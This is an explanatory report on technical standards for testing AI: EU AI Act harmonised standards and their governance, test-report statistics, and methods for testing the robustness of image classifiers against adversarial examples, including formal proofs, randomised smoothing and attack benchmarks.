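# Technical standards for testing AI: robustness, security, bias and disclosure, and how testing differs between sectors

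## What is a technical standard for AI, and what can it specify?

A technical standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a published document that sets requirements or methods people can use to check an AI product, the process behind it, or a test of it. These standards cover robustness (how well a system keeps its performance when conditions change), security (how it withstands attack), bias (whether it treats groups of people differently), and disclosure (what its maker has to tell others about it). Some are finished, but many are still in draft. The main international committee dates only from 2017, according to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

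A standard is "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), a strategy paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes this definition from a joint guide by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Consensus here means general agreement and does not require unanimity. A company's own safety policy, however detailed, falls outside the definition because no recognised body approved it. Adoption is usually voluntary, although some laws attach consequences to particular standards, as EU law does with harmonised standards.

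Six bodies come up often in work on AI standards. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) is the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is its European counterpart, which adopts some SC 42 documents and writes others to support the EU's AI Act. Its parent organisations, CEN and CENELEC, adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up that work (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, writes standards for telecommunications and information technology, including the security of AI systems. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, has run a series of projects on ethical questions in AI since 2016. NIST, a government agency, is running a pilot project in which it writes "zero drafts" of standards and hands them to committees led by the private sector. UNECE, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, hosts the forum where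 governments agree vehicle regulations, which bind the countries that apply them.

### Five things a standard can fix

The US government's Circular A-119, *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, revised in 2016, has a broad definition of "standard" that includes terminology, management practices, test methods, performance specifications and formats for exchanging information. Distinguishing between these is useful for AI because a product can meet one kind of standard without anyone having checked what another kind covers.

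Standards bodies usually define terms early. ISO/IEC 22989:2022 defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. Definitions become outdated, and the amendment on generative AI (models that produce text, images and the like) was still a draft in ISO's June 2026 list of SC 42 projects.

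A management standard covers how an organisation runs its work. ISO/IEC 42001:2023 does this for AI in general. A newer European document, EN 18286:2026, sets requirements for the quality management system of organisations that provide AI systems. It is not specific to any sector, according to *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), a notice from the Estonian standards body EVS. An auditor working from either document checks whether the organisation has the right procedures and follows them, so a firm can conform and still sell a mediocre product.

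Test methods deal more directly with the product. ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022 covers how to assess classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories such as "tumour" and "no tumour". A shared method makes results comparable, but it does not specify how good a result has to be.

A performance threshold addresses that last question, and the clearest AI example is Chinese. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. Numbered GB/T 45654-2025, it has been in effect since 1 November 2025. It lists 31 types of risk and requires that at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs contain none of them. It also bars providers from using a source of training data if more than 5% of the content sampled from it is "illegal and unhealthy" by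 the standard's definition.

Finally, a standard can specify what a document or report must contain. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft from July, offers templates for describing datasets and models. SC 42 has begun a project on the data elements of AI incident reports. A template of this kind can require a provider to state an error rate without setting a maximum for it.

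### Why thresholds are rare

Most AI standards specify a process, a concept or a method. In June 2024 NIST counted only 3 measurement-focused projects among the 28 that SC 42 had published, and 4 among the 33 in progress. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, January 2026), a report for NIST, repeated the observation. A measurement standard does not necessarily set a pass mark, so presumably even fewer standards do.

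The catalogue has grown since NIST's count. As of July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and had 48 in development, while JTC 21 had published 18 and had 35 in development, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. More of the new projects concern testing. ISO's list includes a published overview of how to test AI systems and an early project on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. No title on the list mentions a minimum score, though a standard could still set one in its text. NIST's proposed standard on testing also seems unlikely to set one, because it will offer a general framework built around requirements that each organisation defines for itself. It will not focus on specific test methods.

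*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, concludes that it may not be possible to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every system the Act classes as high-risk, meaning that its use could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. An error rate that is acceptable in a film recommender would be intolerable in a pedestrian detector. The brief proposes that standards instead specify how a provider chooses a metric and a threshold, and what evidence shows that the choice was appropriate.

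The science is also more mature in some areas than others. NIST ranks testing methods among the topics that are urgent and broadly ready for standardisation, but puts test datasets in a lower tier that needs more scientific work first. Without agreed test cases, a threshold means little because a provider can meet it by choosing easier cases. If a standard leaves thresholds out, the provider and whoever checks its reasoning, rather than the committee, must make the hardest decision, which is how good is good enough.

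### "Shall", "should" and "may"

How much a standard requires depends on its verbs. Amironesei and Dunietz follow the ISO/IEC convention, in which "shall" marks a requirement that a product or document must meet to conform, "should" marks a recommendation, "may" marks a permission, and "can" states that something is possible. An organisation is free to ignore a voluntary standard, but a claim to conform is valid only if the organisation meets every applicable "shall".

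In the Chinese standard, the 90% requirement is a "shall", but providers "should" store safety annotation data (the labelled examples that teach a model to respond safely) separately from other data. The assessment appendix accordingly treats separate storage as optional, so a service can pass without it. If a document contains only "should" statements, an assessor has no grounds to fail a service, and the JRC notes that such guidance cannot earn the legal benefit that EU law attaches to harmonised standards.

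### What the standard applies to

Anyone claiming conformity must also specify what conforms, such as a model or a whole system. Amironesei and Dunietz use the word "model" only for the architecture (the structure of the network) and the parameters (the numbers it learned in training). A system is the larger engineered thing that uses the model. For example, a filter that screens a chatbot's answers before the user sees them is part of the system, as are the camera and brakes in a car. The NIST draft covers only models and datasets because NIST judges that documentation practices for whole systems are less mature.

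Testing the model alone can give a very different result from testing the whole system. The State Administration for Market Regulation and its co-issuer define model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so the 90% minimum for acceptable outputs applies to the model. Suppose a model just meets it, with 10% of outputs unacceptable, and a filter blocks four out of five of those. Users then receive unacceptable content in about 2% of cases. Both figures are correct, but a report that gives one without saying whether it describes the model or the system is of little use. A system can also perform worse than its model if its other parts fail.

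Some standards, called horizontal standards, apply to AI in every sector, while sector standards cover one field of use, such as road vehicles or medical devices. SC 42 works mostly on horizontal standards and, according to ISO, has formal links with dozens of other committees, including those for medical equipment, health informatics and intelligent transport. The usual hope is that horizontal standards will supply common concepts and sector standards will add the details. NIST expects sectors will often need their own clarifications and adjustments.

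### The numbers in a test report

Many AI tests are based on counting right and wrong answers, and a single "accuracy" figure leaves out most of what matters. For example, a classifier might check 1,000 cases for a condition that 100 of them have. It has 90% sensitivity, meaning it detects 90% of the true cases, and 90% specificity, meaning it correctly clears 90% of the rest.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
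|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Cleared | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that the classifier wrongly flags, here 90 / 900, or 10%. It always equals one minus the specificity. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 90 / 180, or 50%. So half of the cases flagged by this "90% accurate" classifier are false positives. This happens because non-cases outnumber true cases nine to one, so a 10% error rate among non-cases produces as many flags as a 90% detection rate among true cases.

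In general, if p is the share of true cases in the population,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

In a population where only 10 people in 1,000 have the condition, the same classifier finds 9 of them and wrongly flags 99 of the other 990. Its positive predictive value drops to 9 / 108, or about 8%, although its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. A standard that requires only those two measures therefore leaves out how likely a flagged person is to have the condition, which a doctor or police officer acting on the flag would want to know.

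Every one of these rates comes from a sample, and another sample would have given slightly different figures. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If testers drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a measured rate r from n independent cases, a common approximation is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n).

The sensitivity in the table is estimated from only 100 true cases, so its interval runs from about 84% to 96%. The specificity is estimated from 900 negative cases, so its interval is narrower, from 88% to 92%. When a condition is rare, even a large test set can contain too few true cases to estimate sensitivity precisely.

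The same problem affects pass thresholds. The assessment appendix of the Chinese standard calls for at least 1,000 randomly selected test questions and requires at least 90% of the answers to be acceptable. A service with 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 passes, with an interval from roughly 88% to 92%. A service whose true rate is 89% should fail, but would pass by chance about one time in six. A service would need about 918 acceptable answers for the whole interval to be at or above 90%. The appendix also tests refusals, using at least 300 questions that the model should decline and requiring a refusal rate of at least 95%. A service that just meets that rate on 300 questions has an interval from about 92.5% to 97.5%. The thresholds still have value, but a narrow pass is weaker evidence than it looks. A standard can address this by applying its requirement to the lower end of the interval.

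Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data the system receives in use. Testing on a larger sample of the same kind of data does not correct for it. The move to a population with fewer true cases was a mild example, since the classifier itself worked as well as before. Often the inputs change too, as when a hospital buys a different scanner or a car trained on dry roads drives in snow, and then sensitivity and specificity may fall as well. The confidence interval does not account for this, because the formula assumes that the test cases are a random draw from the cases that matter. A system tested on 100,000 dry-road images can have a very narrow interval around a figure that is wrong for snowy roads.

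## What legal weight do AI standards carry, and who writes them?

Publication by a committee does not in itself give an AI standard legal force, but in the European Union a standard can gain some if the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities take its system to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The first AI standard to be cited is EN 18286:2026, on quality management, nearly three and a half years after the Commission's first request.

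### From legal requirement to citation

Since 1985, legislators have written much of the EU's product law by setting "essential requirements" and leaving standards bodies to supply the technical detail. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 15, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but gives no figures, so an engineer cannot tell from the law alone what to test or how good the result must be. Article 17 also requires the provider to run a quality management system.

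The Commission starts the process with a formal request. It sent its first request on AI to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The AI Act entered into force more than a year later, and in 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that fitted the final law.

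JTC 21 then writes the drafts. National standards bodies appoint its experts. European Commission officials attend as observers and advise on the law, but they have no vote and do no drafting. The Commission counted seven of them in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft standard for the AI Act and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

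The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17, although adopting an existing international standard would have been quicker. It cited "foundational differences" over the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system. ISO's management standards generally define risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gets no presumption of conformity from it.

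When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which any interested party can comment through a national member. The members then normally hold a formal vote. EN 18286 entered its enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. The vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' online catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July.

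The Commission then decides whether the text is good enough to cite. Its reviewers use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should also concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company. EN 18286 fits this last criterion badly, since a quality management standard is about how a company works. Presumably the reviewers allowed for this because Article 17 is about the same thing. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but it says it has no power to interfere with the technical content.

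EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. If a member state or the European Parliament objects that a cited standard does not fully satisfy the law, the Commission must decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A provider does not have to use a cited standard, but if it shows compliance by other means, it has to make the case itself.

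### What EN 18286 covers and what it leaves open

EN 18286 covers Article 17, so it deals with matters such as governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, but it does not cover Articles 9 to 15. A company that makes software for screening job applicants could follow every clause and still have no presumption that the software is accurate, secure or free of unlawful bias. The claim that the standard "changes everything", made in CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, is therefore an exaggeration.

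The recitals of the European Commission's 2025 request tie the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. However, when the Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001, it treated Article 17 as a requirement for which a standard could give that presumption. Its citation of EN 18286 presumably rests on the same view.

In July 2026, Portail Qualité still listed all the other standards that providers need as under development. The table matches the main drafts to the articles of the AI Act by subject. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

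| Draft | Subject | Article |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 |

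The table omits robustness, although the Commission asked for it to be covered. Other accounts of the work programme describe prEN 18229-2 as a draft on accuracy and robustness, but Portail Qualité describes it as one on transparency, and no title on its list of major European projects mentions robustness. JTC 21 may have renumbered the series or moved the subject into another document. Until it publishes a draft with a settled title, a claim that a product "follows prEN 18229-2" could refer either to accuracy and robustness or to transparency.

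### How late standards moved the law

The AI Act's rules for many high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In February 2026, the Commission had not yet cited any harmonised standards for the Act, and it told the Ombudsman that it had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delay. Providers risked facing legal duties without the standards that were supposed to explain how to meet them.

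The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline. The reasons given in its recitals include delays to the standards, to many national authorities and to the arrangements for conformity assessment.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
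|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, and safety components of those products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The dates in the second row apply in full only to some products, because the AI Act leaves others, including road vehicles, mostly to their own sector's law.

The Commission had proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support, but the final regulation sets fixed dates. Fixed dates give companies more certainty, but the duties will begin even if JTC 21 is late again. The Commission would then have to provide a substitute. It could issue guidance or adopt "common specifications", technical rules that it writes itself and that also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 it had no plans for common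 specifications, though it said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

The delay will also matter after 2027, because a system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt from most of them unless its design changes significantly. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit by then, it can keep selling identical units of the same type and model under the same exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Each month of delay therefore increases the number of systems that may never have to meet the standards, which seems to me the most serious consequence of JTC 21's lateness.

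### Who may assess their own systems

For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act and signs a declaration, and no outside body has to examine the system before it goes on sale. The European Parliament and Council note that biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are the only Annex III systems that currently involve notified bodies, which are outside assessors approved by a national authority. Providers of these systems can still choose self-assessment if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications.

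So the maker of the screening software needs no outsider's approval, whether or not it follows a standard. Following a cited standard would strengthen its position if an authority later questioned the result. Without one, the company decides for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means and whether it has achieved it.

For products, the manufacturer instead follows the procedure in its own sector's law, and adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige it to hire an outside assessor. Some of these laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards to all the relevant requirements. The 2026 regulation keeps that option only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements in Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286 does not meet this condition because it covers Article 17. These manufacturers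 therefore cannot assess themselves until the missing standards are finished and harmonised, or common specifications cover the same requirements.

Notified bodies already approved under the product laws can assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months from 27 July 2026. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### The voluntary route in the United States

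The general US approach gives standards no such legal benefit. Companies can choose whether to adopt the standards developed from NIST's zero drafts. Circular A-119 directs federal agencies to prefer voluntary consensus standards to ones they write themselves, but it doesn't bind the companies they regulate. A standard becomes binding when an agency writes it into a rule or a customer writes it into a contract. A court may also treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

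One advantage of voluntary standards is that a late one does not delay a law. A committee can also publish a partial or experimental document without first checking whether it satisfies a statute. But companies have no general assurance that a regulator will accept even full compliance with a voluntary standard, and they may face no consequence for ignoring one until something goes wrong.

### The objection to private rule-making

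The EU's approach gives private committees more influence over the law. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about this to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that standards with legal effects should come from an open and balanced process. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings, and to make consultants name their clients.

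The complaint has more force for AI standards than for standards on, say, bolt strength. Bram Vranken, a researcher at the group, says that standard-setting is implementing requirements on fundamental rights, fairness and bias for the first time, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, a repost of press coverage. A committee that chooses how to measure bias is partly deciding which unequal outcomes count as a problem, and engineers have no special authority on that question.

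Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the bodies involved in the work. Their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else took part or whom they work for. When the campaigners asked the European Commission for experts' affiliations, it replied that it held no documents containing them. The Commission says the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert.

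The available figures do not establish who dominates JTC 21. In a sample that Corporate Europe Observatory examined, 16% of members came from academia and 9% from civil society. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The two results may be compatible, since the Commission's total includes two more categories, and an "independent" could be a consultant with corporate clients. But the questionnaire results are on a closed platform, so outsiders cannot check the categories or how many experts answered.

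### Paywalls and the Malamud judgment

Standards bodies earn money by selling their documents, so people may have to pay to read rules that affect their rights. Carl Malamud's organisation, Public.Resource.Org, and the group Right to Know challenged this practice. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in their favour, finding an overriding public interest in disclosing the harmonised standards they had requested. The Court had already held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

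The Commission reads the 2024 judgment narrowly. It holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the public has no equivalent right to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It also says that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. On the Commission's reading, EN 18286 has been open to access requests since its citation, while the drafts on risk, bias and security remain closed.

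The judgment does not clearly support the second half of that position. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission's distinction is legally reasonable, but in practice it gives the public a right to read the rules only after the committee has made the important choices. The public enquiry helps, but it shows outsiders a finished draft, not the options the experts rejected.

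### The reply, and the price of speed

The Commission's main defence is that technical standards need technical experts, and that the companies that build AI know how it works and will have to use the standards. The campaigners want rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission argues that such a rule would exclude the providers of AI systems from JTC 21. This is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest but a weak one to publishing them, because a committee can keep its industry experts and still say who employs them.

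The Commission also points to the interests already represented in the process. Organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions follow JTC 21 with the help of EU money. Small Business Standards leads the working group drafting the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The funding is modest. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) receives about €366,000 a year for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part. ETUC also leads a task group on inclusiveness and publishes a newsletter that CEN and CENELEC cite as evidence of their openness. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) gave the dates of the committee's next plenary meeting and promised a report on it. Such reports are useful, but they are a participant's summaries rather than the minutes.

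Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a summary of the decision, reports that she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society. But she gave the campaigners some support by encouraging the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and by making a series of suggestions. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, which regards the internal procedures of CEN and CENELEC as a matter for those bodies.

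Under pressure to finish, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025. These gave the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the work, and allowed a standard to go from a successful enquiry to publication without a separate formal vote. EN 18286 went through a formal vote anyway, but later standards may not.

Both measures save time by reducing the number of people who can delay a text, which is awkward for documents whose authority rests on consensus. The formal vote is the national bodies' last chance to reject changes made after the enquiry, and well-resourced companies can staff a small drafting group more easily than trade unions or consumer groups can. But a slow process also excludes such groups, which, according to the Commission, name the length of the process and the cost of taking part among their main difficulties. A faster process could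 suit them better if they could see who was drafting the text and what had changed since they last read it.

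## How is robustness tested, and what does a pass prove?

The AI Act requires an appropriate level of robustness from high-risk systems, but no harmonised standard yet explains how to test for it. The international series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most current AI. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that surveys methods and sets no requirements. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is an international standard on formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Part 3 has the same main title and covers statistical methods, but ISO/IEC's December 2025 text is a draft. Voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards body's record, and ISO's June 2026 list still had it at that stage.

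In Part 1, ISO/IEC defines robustness as an AI system's ability to keep performing equally well in all circumstances. Nobody can test every circumstance, so testers have to choose. The Part 3 draft divides circumstances by the system's domain, meaning the range of inputs it is meant to handle. For a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany, a noisy recording is a difficult case inside the domain, while Austrian German lies outside it. A provider can test both, but good results on noisy recordings don't establish anything about performance on Austrian German.

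### Adversarial examples and local robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In an image, the change can be too small for a person to notice.

An experiment by Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, helps to explain why such small changes work. They trained a network on medical images, then altered each training image by at most 4/255 of the brightness range so that the network mistook it for a randomly chosen class. They then trained a second network on the altered images, labelled with those wrong classes. To a radiologist, these would look like the original images with scrambled labels. But the second network scored 59% on normal, correctly labelled tissue images, where guessing would score about 11%, and the only useful information in its training set was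 in the tiny alterations. Networks evidently rely on faint patterns that do help to predict the class, and an attacker can reverse those patterns without visibly changing the image.

Local robustness is the property that rules this out around one input. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Here ε is the largest distance the tester allows between the original input and the altered one. Two measures of distance are common. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 8/255 lets every colour value in an image change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which combines the changes across the whole image.

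ISO/IEC calls this kind of property "stability". It also uses "sensitivity" to mean how much an output varies with the input, not the true positive rate. A classifier that labels every image "car" is perfectly stable but useless, so a stability result needs an accuracy figure beside it.

### Proof with interval bounds

A formal method is meant to cover every x′ at once. According to ISO/IEC's Part 2, the tester defines the network as a mathematical function, states the property to prove, and applies a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Interval bounds are among the simplest of these methods. The tester replaces a single number with a range containing every value it could take, then passes that range through the network.

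Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which could be the brightness of two pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

and outputs "car" if y is positive. The max(0, ·) step, called a ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. For the input (0.8, 0.5), y is 1.3 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the output is "car". The table carries the ranges through for two values of ε, using the ℓ∞ distance.

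| Quantity | At the input itself | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 0.9 to 1.7 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| h₁ | 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 0.9 to 1.7 |
| h₂ | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.7 |
| y | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.3 to 1.2 |

The lowest possible y comes from the lowest h₁ and the highest h₂. For ε = 0.1, this minimum is 1.1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.1. Because it is positive, the network outputs "car" for every input in the range, which sampling could not prove, however many inputs were tested.

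For ε = 0.2 the computed range of y includes negative numbers, so the method is inconclusive. The network is still robust there, because the true minimum of y is 0.1. The computed range goes lower because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.6, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 1.0, and no single input has both. At ε = 0.3 the output can change, since the input (0.8, 0.2) gives y = 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.1. This network is robust for any ε below 0.25, but interval bounds can prove it only below 0.125.

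An exact solver would close the gap by treating x₁ > x₂ and x₁ < x₂ as separate cases. But each ReLU whose input might be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 50 of them allow up to 2⁵⁰, or about a thousand trillion. Faster methods give looser bounds, and the looseness tends to build up from layer to layer. ISO/IEC acknowledges in Part 2 that formal methods can have problems with scale, though it considers them applicable to all types of neural network. A formal test of a very large model is likely to return "inconclusive" rather than a pass or a fail.

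A proof of local robustness applies to only one input. A provider that reports verifying 95% of its test images has a separate proof for each of those images, but none for the next image a user uploads. Part 2 also describes global properties, which hold for all possible inputs. These are practical where each input has a physical meaning, as in an aircraft collision avoidance system, because an engineer can state the valid range of each one. They are impractical for street photographs because nobody knows how to define the set of all valid ones.

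### Certification with random noise

Randomised smoothing can handle models that are too large for the proofs above because it does not examine a network's internal calculations. The tester runs the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added to every value, and takes the most common answer. This procedure is in effect a new, "smoothed" classifier.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, which follows a normal distribution. Let pA be the probability that the model returns the leading class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

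R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. Moving the input by a distance d moves all its noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. At worst, this lowers the leading class's score from 1.28 to 1.28 − d/σ and raises the runner-up's from −1.28 to −1.28 + d/σ. Both classes reach a 50% share at d = 0.64. Below that distance, the leading class must still win the vote.

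The tester has to estimate pA. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies return the leading class, the 95% confidence interval for pA runs from about 88% to 92%, the same as in the Chinese safety test, which had the same counts. A careful tester uses the lower end, which reduces R to about 0.59, and accepts a roughly 2.5% chance that the true pA is even lower. The certificate applies a theorem to an estimate, so it can be wrong in a way that a formal proof cannot.

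A radius of 0.64 also allows only a small change to the image. One colour value could change by 64% of its range if nothing else changed. If the change is spread evenly over the about 150,000 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value can move by less than half a step out of 255. More noise gives a larger radius for the same pA, but it also obscures the image, which tends to lower pA. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so it does not apply if a provider sells the original model to avoid running it 1,000 times per image.

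The Part 3 draft does not mention randomised smoothing. Its nearest equivalent, which ISO/IEC calls statistical reliability engineering, estimates how likely a perturbation is to change the output and compares that probability with a limit set in advance. This is weaker evidence. If one perturbation in a million changes the answer, a test with 10,000 random perturbations has a 99% chance of finding none, while an attacker would look for one directly. The draft therefore warns that these methods are not "sound", meaning they give no guarantee.

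### Corruption suites and attack suites

The more common approach is to run the same accuracy test under normal and altered conditions and measure the drop. For images, testers can use a ready-made test set such as ImageNet-C, which contains altered versions of the validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-C applies 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather effect and digital distortion at five levels of severity, according to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), so each photograph has 95 altered versions.

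Replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so text has no natural equivalent of a small change in brightness. The Part 3 draft instead suggests changes that should not affect the output, such as swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors or adding a random web address to a social media post. The tester counts how often the output changes. This test compares the system's outputs only with each other, so it needs no labelled data but cannot detect an answer that is wrong both times.

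Attack suites search for the most damaging change to an input within a set limit. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, uses a suite called AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, some using the model's internal calculations and others only its outputs. A model gets credit for an image only if it classifies the image correctly and every attack fails. The best results as of July 2026 are in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of very small images sorted into 10 and 100 classes, respectively.

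| Benchmark | Limit on the change | Top model, normal images | Top model, under attack | Best undefended model, normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Even the most robust ImageNet model on the leaderboard fails on 38% of images when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4 steps out of 255. It also misclassifies unaltered images more than twice as often as the best undefended model. Part of that difference arises because the two models have different architectures. When Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same architecture, the robust ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate. The leaderboard has no models newer than 2024, so it may understate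 what current methods could achieve.

An attack result such as the 62.1% is also an upper limit on the share of test images where the model is robust, because a better attack could reduce the figure. Formal proofs give a lower limit, because the model may also be robust on images where the proof is inconclusive. A provider that reports both figures gives a range that contains the true share.

### What broken defences taught testers

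Many early defences against adversarial examples looked strong until someone tested them properly. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review and testing tool, reports that AutoAttack's developers, Croce and Hein, re-tested more than 50 defended models and found that earlier evaluations had overestimated their robustness, often by more than 10 percentage points.

The weakness was usually in the test. Many attacks follow the gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. Some defences made the gradient useless, for instance by rounding the input or adding randomness. Gradient attacks then failed, but the inputs that fooled the model still existed, and a different kind of attack could find them. Other evaluations stopped the attack after too few steps.

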